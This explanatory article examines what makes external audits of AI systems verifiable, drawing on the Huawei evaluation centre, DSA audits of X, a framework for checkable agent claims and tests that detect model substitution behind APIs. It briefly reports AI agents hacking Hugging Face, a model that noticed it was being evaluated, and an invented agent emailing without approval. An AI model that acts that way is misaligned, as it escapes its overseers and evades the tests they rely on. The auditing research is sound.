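# What makes external audits of AI systems verifiable in practice

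## What an external audit is, and why access is not enough

In an external audit, a party outside an organisation systematically examines evidence about what the organisation claims or does, and judges it against stated criteria. Companies have long had their accounts checked this way, but the practice is new for companies that build AI systems. There, the auditor examines what a developer says about its models, safeguards or conduct, and reports whether the evidence supports it. Much of the debate so far has been about access, meaning how much of the model and the company's files the auditor can see. Auditors need access, but a case from telecommunications shows that an auditor can have a great deal of it and still be unable to confirm the claim that matters.

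### Huawei's source code

In November 2010 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risk of having Huawei products in national networks. Huawei owned the laboratory, but its staff of about forty needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined the products' source code, the instructions as programmers write them. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators.

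Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a build process produces from source code. So the evaluators had to show that the source code they held was the code used to build the binaries running on deployed equipment. In a test that engineers call binary equivalence, the centre builds the product from its copy of the source and compares the result with the version that Huawei built in China and released.

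The test failed for years. The HCSEC Oversight Board, a supervisory body under the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in 2019 that only one of four pilot products had a validated repeatable build, and that no British operator had been able to deploy that version. It concluded that nobody could be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code running in British networks. The cause was Huawei's build process. Its configuration management was poor, its tools did not always give the same output twice, and the centre could not recreate its build environments. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters was sending only a subset of the code, covering the features that British operators had bought.

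The government's experts did not believe that Chinese state interference explained the defects. The case therefore shows that untidy engineering can make an audit fail even when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, which gave confidence that it had inspected those particular products, but not that they were of good quality. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded further progress on binary equivalence but no overall improvement towards the software quality that the government's experts expected.

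### Audit, evaluation and verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, evaluation and audit, terms that people use loosely. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and it need not start from a claim. An audit can include both. In an audit, a qualified party examines activities, records, technologies and claims in order to assure someone else that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A benchmark score is the result of an evaluation, and it becomes audit evidence once somebody has settled which promise it is meant to test and what score would break that promise.

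Deep access does not by itself make an evaluation an audit. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to understand how the company's AI agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no payment. OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes were out of scope, so the work usefully described how the agents behaved but left open whether the company had handled the matter properly.

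Audits can also be internal or external. In an internal audit, the organisation's own team checks the system, usually to improve a product before release or to prepare for regulation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders put little trust in these audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results. External audits instead suffer from limited access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that external researchers can often only query the deployed system, whereas internal teams may see everything.

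*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) illustrates what outsiders miss. It audits how an AI companion called Lita describes itself by comparing what users believed about the system with implementation records of which mechanisms had actually run. The comparison can reveal that users accepted a claim although the mechanism behind it never ran, or that they accepted a claim the records can neither confirm nor refute, which should be judged "undecidable". Both findings require the logs and the source code, so only the operator and researchers given access by the operator can use the method.

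HCSEC fell between the two types, because the company it audited owned it and the state supervised it. The Oversight Board therefore commissioned the accountants Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence every year.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have settled terms for this kind of work, many of them defined in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of historical financial statements. The accounting firm BDO followed that standard in its audit of the social network X, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). The Digital Services Act is the European Union law that requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit at least once a year.

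| Part | What it is | In the audit of X |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The organisation answerable for the thing under audit | X Internet Unlimited Company |
| Auditor | The independent party that gathers evidence and concludes | BDO |
| Users | Those who will rely on the report | X, the European Commission and the national regulator |
| Subject matter | The thing under audit | X's systems and processes for complying with the Act, from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 |
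| Criteria | The rules or standards for judging it | The Act's obligations, one by one |
| Evidence | What the auditor collects | Inquiries, documents and test results |
| Conclusion | The verdict | "Positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" |

Each part can fail separately. The subject matter, for example, can be too narrow. Ernst & Young reported no major concerns about HCSEC's independence, but the Oversight Board had agreed beforehand that the audit would not assess the staff's technical competence or the quality of their testing. The auditors' findings concerned delays, with Huawei late in answering five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. A report like this can be clean even if nobody knows what code the networks run.

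Audit criteria vary widely in how precisely they define what to check. One article of the Act requires a single electronic point of contact for the authorities, which BDO could check by looking for the link. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" to such things as civic discourse and public health, and BDO's report leaves it to X to interpret those requirements and develop benchmarks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first round of audits, which covered nineteen services, and found that on these two articles the auditors had mostly checked procedure, such as whether the platform had a documented process and whether it had linked each risk it identified to some mitigation.

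A fair objection to verifiability is that if auditors can only confirm what is easy to confirm, demanding checkable claims may fill audits with trivial ones. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation can make itself auditable without making itself safe. The obvious remedy is better criteria, but they are hard to write.

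Evidence can be missing even where the criterion is clear. Article 34(3) requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. Albert reports that FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, reached "no conclusion" on this requirement because it could not verify that X had kept the documents or had ever produced them.

BDO's audit of X shows how much a one-word conclusion can hide. Of 75 requirements, 51 were rated positive or positive with comments. For another 14, no relevant event had occurred during the period, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes. BDO gave no opinion on the remaining ten because the Commission had open proceedings on them and BDO considered that it could not obtain enough evidence. The overall opinion was "negative", although BDO said it would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. Someone who reads only the overall opinion cannot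 tell whether X failed a requirement or BDO did not reach an opinion on it. Accountants usually call withholding an opinion in this way a disclaimer of opinion, and whether the Act permits it is disputed. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) finds nothing in the law that lets auditors skip a provision because a regulator is investigating it.

ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two strengths of conclusion. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, which gives high confidence short of certainty. It then states that the company complied in all material respects, where "material" means large enough to affect the decisions of the report's users. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, often mainly asking questions and checking that figures are plausible, and reports that nothing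 came to its attention to suggest a failure. The two conclusions sound alike to a lay reader, though reasonable assurance takes much more work. BDO worked to reasonable assurance. The HCSEC Oversight Board was using the words in their everyday sense when it wrote that it could offer "only limited assurance" about Huawei.

### What an auditor can have access to

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save these at intervals, and each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. Training can produce many checkpoints that behave differently, and the developer may train the chosen one further before release. The public uses a model inside a *system configuration*, which consists of the standing instructions the model receives, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can operate, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. A *log*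 is a record that software writes as events happen, with details such as who sent a request, which model answered and whether a filter was triggered.

With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and observe its outputs. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also inspect the internals, including the weights and the intermediate computations. *Grey-box* access is in between: the auditor sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds *outside-the-box* access, which covers code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. Outside-the-box access matters most for many claims about a company's conduct, because an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether a safety team signed off on a release.

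HCSEC's evaluators had close to white-box access, but they could not confirm that what they examined matched what was in use. An AI auditor with a full set of weights is in the same position until someone shows that the public service runs that checkpoint in the configuration tested. Even tests on the right model may yield nothing. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results on an Anthropic model because the model was too often aware that it was under evaluation. Auditors also need data and computing power, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which raises the possibility that more of one resource could make up for less of another when a firm refuses to open its model.

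### From verifiable claims to frontier AI auditing

The idea that AI developers should make claims others can check took shape in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Companies had by then published many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone followed them. The report proposed verifiable claims instead, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and argument. This standard is deliberately looser than mathematical proof. The report's model was aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology around airline safety, much more than because of the manufacturer's publicity.

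The report then made ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware, including audit trails for safety-critical systems, security features in AI chips, and a detailed measurement of the computing power behind a single project. Its only recommendation on third-party auditing was a task force to study how to conduct and fund it, which suggests that little such auditing existed at the time. The report also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification alone would not make developers responsible.

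The 2020 report looked for ways developers could substantiate their claims, and six years later *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed something far more demanding. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, had moved from OpenAI to AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The paper concerns "frontier" developers, those whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. It proposes that auditors use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify these companies' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would also examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can give.

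Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They report that most outside assessments now rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Their proposal depends on meaningful standards to audit against, which barely exist yet.

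Access turns into verification only when several other conditions hold, and the later ones tend to depend on the earlier:

1. The developer states the claim so that it can fail, and the parties settle beforehand what would count as failure.
2. The auditor can identify exactly which model and configuration it examined, and users know how long the finding applies. This is where HCSEC was stuck.
3. A recorded link runs from the claim to the tests and on to the item tested, so that someone else can repeat the check.
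4. The records reveal omissions. FTI could not get this far with X's risk documents.
5. The auditor's access goes as deep as its conclusion requires.
6. Where a developer cannot hand over its weights or data, some other means exists of checking claims about them.
7. The auditor can report an unwelcome result, whoever appointed it and whoever pays.

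## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

Suppose a company tells its customers that its AI agent, a model that can send email or run programs for a user, "is safe". An auditor could read every log the company keeps and still not know what would make the statement false, because the company hasn't defined "safe". One leaked document might disprove the claim, or it might not count because the user had asked the agent to send it. The company can answer any bad finding by saying that it meant something narrower, and a critic can treat any mishap as proof that the claim is false.

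Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out what such a claim lacks. Under their definition, published in October, a claim about an agent is auditable, or checkable, when the parties have fixed four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy that the agent must follow, and which version of it;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
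4. the decision rule, meaning which evidence leads to which verdict.

The version matters because companies revise their policies often. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic put into effect five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the company said it had followed its policy that spring, it could mean any of four versions. An auditor's trust in a record also depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. It matters, too, when the record was made. A configuration file exists before the agent runs and can show what the agent was able to do, but only a record of the run can show what it did.

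Record-keeping laws do not fill these gaps. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of system. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

### Three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that a genuine action in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

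The first two verdicts need very different amounts of evidence. Let S be the set of actions in scope and R the set of actions the auditor can see. The claim is that every action in S complied. A single violation in both S and R proves the claim false. To support the claim, the auditor must first show that R includes every action in S, and then that every action in S complied. If an agent sent 1,000 emails and the auditor can match 999 of them to approvals, the last one could still be a violation. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a company's own logs are not enough to rule this out.

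A claim is harder to disprove when the violation is something missing. An auditor who finds no approval for an email can conclude that nobody approved it only if the log where approvals are supposed to be recorded is complete for the relevant period.

This rule is strict, since one unapproved email among 10,000 refutes a claim about "every" email. Financial auditors, by contrast, usually test samples and disregard errors that are not material. Zhao and colleagues include neither practice. But a company that cannot honestly promise "every" could instead claim that at least 99.9% of the emails met the policy. The auditor would then need to find eleven violations among the 10,000 to refute that claim. It can also be checked, provided the company sets the percentage in advance.

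### An example: "a person approves every external email"

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. They constructed the records themselves and did not run an agent. In the case, a firm uses an agent to read one folder of documents, summarise them and send them by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but does not say whether a click in a chat window counts as approval or whether the person has to see the attachment.

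Three systems keep relevant records. The agent writes its own log. An authorization server issues *grants*, which are signed permissions for particular actions. Every outgoing email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery and computes a *hash* of each attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Zhao and colleagues use these records to fill in a worksheet, shortened here.

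| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A person approves every external email." |
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3. Each email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant listing its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. |
| Actions and period | All of the agent's emails in March 2026 that carried an attachment and went outside the firm |
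| Records and writers | The agent writes its own log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts above. The gateway log, if complete for March, shows what went out, and the server's log should hold a grant for each email. |
| Result | Contradicted, by an email labelled tx-23 |
| Gaps to fix | Among others: log a shared identifier with every email, and have the gateway check for a grant before delivery |
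| Out of reach | What the approver understood or intended; who is legally responsible |

The rewritten claim is that the agent followed version 3 of P-7 whenever it emailed an attachment outside the firm in March. This is narrower than the firm's original claim. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, so it would still be true if the agent pasted a confidential passage into the body of such an email. It also allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. Unlike with the original wording, though, a customer can see these limits.

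The verdict depends on the evidence the auditor has, and Zhao and colleagues go through several states of it.

In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, and it lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. That mismatch is worth reporting as a finding about the set-up. But the configuration contains no record of emails, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the claim about March is true.

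In State B, all three logs are available for email tx-19, sent on 4 March. The agent's log refers to grant g-5531. The server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez approved that grant for this recipient and this attachment. Four seconds after the approval, the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient with a matching hash. The three separately written records agree, so this email met the policy. To verify the claim about March, an auditor must still find the same match for every other email.

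State C concerns tx-23, which the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under Alvarez's account, but refers to no grant. The gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant for this email. That contradicts the claim about March, even if every other email complied. Under its original wording, the firm could have replied that a person did approve the email by clicking "confirm" in the chat. The worksheet rules out that reply in advance, because P-7 requires a grant. The verdict leaves open whether Alvarez meant to send the email, since the records establish only that the interface logged a confirmation under the account.

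In State D the agent's log for another email, tx-31, refers to no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake, and the verdict on this email is undecidable. A rule like this could reward a firm for losing inconvenient logs. Zhao and colleagues therefore want auditors to report a lost log as a failing in its own right, and they leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is silent. (In a fifth state, a validly signed log turns out to lack an email.)

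Nobody has yet tested the method on real audits. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. The method also can't be applied to some rules. If a policy forbids the agent to disclose "identifying information", someone has to judge what each email means, which can't be determined from a log field.

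### What accountants require of criteria

Zhao and colleagues adapted their definition from the conditions that accountants check before they accept an assurance job. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets these out in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the standard that BDO followed in its audit of X. The auditor must expect to be able to obtain the evidence, and the criteria must be suitable and available to the report's users. If a condition fails and the client cannot fix it, the auditor has to decline the job as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires the audit. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly advises lawmakers against requiring training-data disclosures that nobody can verify, unless the law also creates the means of verifying them.

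The IAASB gives five tests of suitable criteria and adds that "vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify. The tests can be applied to a commitment in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which the company still listed as current on 2 December 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". These guards are separate models that screen requests and answers, in this case to stop people from using Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons.

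| Test | What it requires | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps users of the report make decisions | Passes. Users want to know whether people can trick the model into helping with weapons. |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing likely to affect those decisions | Doubtful. Trusted users can have exemptions from the guards, and the commitment sets no limit on these. |
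| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | Fails. Two auditors could attack the guards in different ways and disagree about which is more robust. |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Doubtful. Anthropic may change the details and judges for itself whether the new measures are as robust. |
| Understandability | Users can understand the result | Doubtful. "At least as robust" could mean on average or against every kind of attack. |

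"Completeness" in this table is a property of the criteria, and is separate from whether a log contains every event.

A checkable version of the commitment might read: "From 1 August to 31 October 2026, every classifier guard on our public products was at least as hard to defeat as our initial Constitutional Classifiers, by the test below." The four elements could then look like this:

- *Policy and version:* version 3.4, with a definition of "robust". One team of attackers gets a fixed number of hours against the current guard, and an equally skilled team gets the same hours against the initial one. Both try to extract harmful answers to the same list of questions. The current guard is at least as robust if its attackers succeed on no more questions, within an agreed margin for chance.
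- *Actions and period:* every version of the guards that ran on public products in those three months, with the exemptions in force reported separately.
- *Records and writers:* Anthropic's release system logs the guard versions and exemptions, and the auditor writes the test results.
- *Decision rule:* one guard version that does worse by more than the margin contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor must have tested every version and found none that does. If Anthropic can no longer run the initial classifiers, or did not keep one of the later versions, the claim is undecidable unless another version has already contradicted it.

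The two teams need equal time because replaying old attacks would favor the newer classifiers, whose developers may have trained them on those attacks. The rewritten claim also shows that Anthropic would have to keep the initial classifiers in working order, starting now, for as long as the promise stands.

An auditor who supported this claim would not have shown that the initial classifiers were good enough. The IAASB lets auditors examine one aspect of a subject when only that aspect has suitable criteria. But it tells them to consider whether examining that aspect alone meets the users' needs, and whether the organisation is leaving out more important activities with worse results.

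Other commitments in the same policy are already close to checkable. Anthropic undertakes to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. The company has also clarified a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress. It explained in April 2026 that readers had complained the wording could refer either to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers. It said it meant capabilities, and the current version includes a worked example. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A reader who doubled the 9 would get 18, and would think the company had crossed the threshold much sooner.

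A goal can come with a test and still lack a rule for deciding whether it has been met. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company was to report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It marked the goal as completed in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison gives outsiders more evidence than a bare assurance would, but Anthropic had not said how to weigh one serious weakness against ten minor ones, and it judged its own result.

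### How developers' public claims fare

Developers also make claims about test results, but a log of actions can't settle these. For these claims, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

A benchmark by Zhao and colleagues shows why a claim needs enough detail to be checked. It uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to score methods for spotting agents that have more privileges than their task requires. One method combines five rules based on published security guidance and gets an overall score of 0.654 out of 1. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure, but a method that flags every configuration as over-privileged gets 0.601. The combined rules beat that method by between 0.06 and 0.26 on four of the sources and do slightly worse on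 the other two. Their best score, 0.961, comes from a source on which a rule that looks only at the order of entries gets 1.000, which suggests that the score reflects how the data was assembled. A checkable version of the claim would have to specify the version tested, give the results for each source and include the trivial method for comparison.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that an outsider could directly verify only 21% of them, or about 13, using only the information released alongside each claim. He scored the claims on a six-field rubric for reproducibility, meaning whether someone else could repeat the work behind them. Claims failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or outsiders lacked access to the setting in which the developer had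 run the evaluation.

Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and the exact percentage deserves little weight. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The causes of failure are more informative, because an external audit would fix only some of them. An auditor with access to the company's systems can see the evaluation setting and ask for the missing steps of the procedure, but can't use that access to determine what an ambiguous sentence meant.

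Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study that used a different measure, found better results overall, but safety claims were less well supported than the rest. It rated 412 claims from the reports of HELM, a benchmarking project, and from model cards, the summary documents that developers publish with their models. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

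*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the commitments they made to the US government in 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 52%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These low scores do not prove that companies break their promises, because a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would also score zero. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, many of these promises would count as undecidable rather than contradicted. As a remedy, the study recommends that companies verifiably disclose how they meet their commitments.

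### Box-ticking and gaming

Precise criteria can also make an audit worse. A company that knows exactly what the auditor will measure can improve the measured result while neglecting the safety it is meant to reflect. It will also prefer to make claims that it is sure will pass. Companies do face this temptation. *Don't Trust the Process* notes that developers who are racing each other may misrepresent how well their systems perform or overstate their commitment to responsible development.

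Anthropic's documents illustrate the worry about trivial claims. The company plans to commission a third-party review about once a year, and its policy limits this to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can check whether 200 employees received a report, but the claims that matter most are in the report itself. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is "low", and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Records alone cannot settle these claims. An auditor can check facts they rest on, such as whether the company ran its alignment tests on the model in question, but must then judge whether the argument holds.

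Strict criteria can also count sensible behaviour as a breach. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. It said that the delay had given its staff time to get better at drawing out the model's full abilities, which improved the tests. It then clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months. An auditor would have had to record a breach, even if the late tests were more useful than punctual ones. But if the policy had promised "regular" evaluations instead of giving a number, nobody could have said that Anthropic was late, or noticed when it doubled the interval.

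Brundage and colleagues also worry that frontier AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Their 2026 proposal would let auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's, and adjust the scope when new problems come up. It also calls for protecting audit criteria against gaming. The IAASB similarly warns that a financial auditor who discusses the detailed procedures and their timing with the client may make them too predictable to be effective.

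Zhao and colleagues advise the auditor and the operator to agree on the decision rule before anyone examines the records. The auditor can do this and still keep the test items secret, as examiners do when they publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. In the classifier guards example, Anthropic and the auditor would agree on the hours, the margin for chance and what counts as a harmful answer, but the auditor would keep the questions and the planned attacks secret.

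An auditor can also do open-ended testing, spending part of its time looking for problems that no claim mentions. It might report these as findings without a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted", and a serious finding could become a criterion in the next audit. However, open-ended testing makes results harder to compare between companies, and a company with a bad result can complain that the auditor changed the standard partway through. The auditor could weaken that complaint by writing down its own measures, with a date, before it sees the evidence.

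On balance, the objection is a good one against audits that consist only of checkable claims, but it is a much weaker defence of vague claims, which are even easier to satisfy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and that "They decide what is a good argument." Anthropic partly concedes this, acknowledging that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment and saying that third parties should ultimately determine which safety arguments are adequate. Letting auditors choose their own measures helps only if they are willing to choose demanding ones, and a company that picks its own auditor can look for one that is unwilling to do so.

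## Identifying what was audited and how long the finding applies

In the classifier guards example, the auditor needed to know every version of the guards that had run on Anthropic's public products over three months. It could not have worked that out from the products' names, because a company can replace the checkpoint, reword the system prompt, loosen a filter, add a tool or route some requests to a cheaper model without changing a product's name.

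Providers announce some of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a small model from the French developer Mistral to an entirely different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting the switch from outside and finding it confirmed in the company's public changelog. Providers themselves miss other changes at first. The same paper cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

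A model's name is even less reliable evidence of what was tested when access comes through a reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. An API is the channel through which programs send requests to a hosted model. Shadow APIs are unofficial services that resell this access, often in countries the developer does not serve. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints, the addresses at which a service offers a particular model, by comparing answers to specially written questions with those of known models. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow services. Some of the 187 papers may therefore attribute results to models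 that did not produce them.

### Identifiers that stay fixed

The most exact identifier for a model is a cryptographic hash of its weights, like the hashes the mail gateway computed for attachments in the email example. The common SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Large models come in many files, so the developer lists each file with its hash in a *manifest* and then hashes the manifest. This produces one short identifier for the whole model, which the developer can give to an auditor or publish without revealing the weights.

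Anyone can compute a hash, so a match does not show who made the file. To show this, the developer signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way. A valid signature shows whose key signed the model and that nobody has altered the files since, but it does not show whether the model is safe.

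The rest of the system needs identifiers too, because the same weights can behave very differently under another system prompt.

| Part of the system | Stable identifier | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the signed manifest | The public service may run other weights |
| System prompt | Hash of the exact text | Software may insert further text when a request arrives |
| Filters | Version and threshold of each filter | The company may exempt some customers |
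| Tools | Hash of each tool's definition and permissions | The program behind the definition may change on someone else's server |
| Routing | Version of the routing rules | Rules that depend on traffic can send the same request to different models |
| Datasets | Hash of a frozen copy | A benchmark may keep its name after its makers correct the questions |

The company can list all of these in one configuration file and hash that file too. If it records this hash in the log entry for each request, an auditor can later establish which release produced a given answer. The auditor should compute the hashes itself, on the machine where it runs its tests, because those in the company's documentation may not match the system being tested.

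In one respect, an AI auditor has an easier job than the Huawei centre in Banbury, which had to rebuild binaries from source code. An AI company just copies the weights to its servers, so an auditor can reasonably ask for an exact match. The exception is when providers *quantise* the weights, as many do, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory. This changes the hash and may slightly change the behaviour, so the auditor needs a record of the conversion to repeat it and compare the results.

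A system prompt's hash changes even when someone only corrects a comma. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) analyses this kind of problem in record systems generally. An organisation may declare one rule for when two records refer to the same thing, while its software applies another. Ordinary consistency checks can miss the mismatch because each record is correct on its own. In Case's example, a version field goes up with every edit to a text, although the organisation has declared that a rule stays the same as long as its content does. Case's test for a single mechanism counts splitting one thing into several as a failure, but not lumping different things together. Lumping is more dangerous for AI audits, and it happens, for example, when a product keeps its name after its checkpoint changes. An auditor therefore needs a hash to record exactly what it tested and a written rule for which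 differences matter.

### Testing the deployed model from outside

Someone with only API access cannot compute a hash of the weights. They can compare the model's answers with those from a copy they trust, but they can't rely on an exact match because most models choose their words partly at random. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with the randomness turned off, API answers to 100 questions never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of two models. The paper attributes this to differences in hardware and software.

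The outsider therefore has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do so roughly as follows:

1. The auditor picks prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. It collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference model, 250 in all, each up to 50 tokens long. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
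3. It collects the same number from the API, with the same setting for randomness, known as the *temperature*.
4. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. This is their similarity.
5. It computes a distance, *D* = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the API answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).
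6. It shuffles the 500 answers into two random groups and recomputes *D*, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* as large as the real one, it concludes that the two sources differ.

If both sets come from the same model, an API answer resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. If answers within each group agree at 12 positions on average, but answers from different groups agree at only 10, then *D* = 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. The shuffling shows whether chance could explain a gap that large.

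A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations, the median power was 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. Power was much lower against the mildest quantisation. The test always detected a swap to a different model, except when both models belonged to Meta's Llama family, where power fell to around 75% for some pairs.

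Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One provider's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another company, did. This does not prove that the provider had substituted anything, since undisclosed sampling settings could also make the answers less varied. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that alter a model's output.

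A cheating provider can replace the model on only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the original model's answers with answers from a quantised version, the equality test did no better than chance. Simpler checks did badly even when every answer came from a quantised model. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions apart were right about half the time, and one large Llama model scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge benchmark in its original form and 77.8% when quantised.

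The test is also harder because honest providers serve the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this by calibrating its test against 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of one. With that allowance, the equality test and another earlier method could no longer detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

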